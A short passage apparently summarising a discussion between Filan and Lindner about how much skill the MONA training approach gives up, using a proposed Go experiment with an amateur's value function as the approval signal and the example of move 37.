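How much skill MONA gives up is still mostly guesswork. Filan proposed measuring it by training a Go program with a strong amateur's value function as the approval signal and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that move 37 was a good example of the lost skill, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously immediately. Other surprising computer moves make sense to people after about ten moves of lookahead, in games that last around 200. An amateur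 who could look that far ahead before judging might therefore approve of many of them. Lindner liked the proposal and guessed that, with a good enough judge, such a program could become significantly superhuman but would still miss some exceptional moves.
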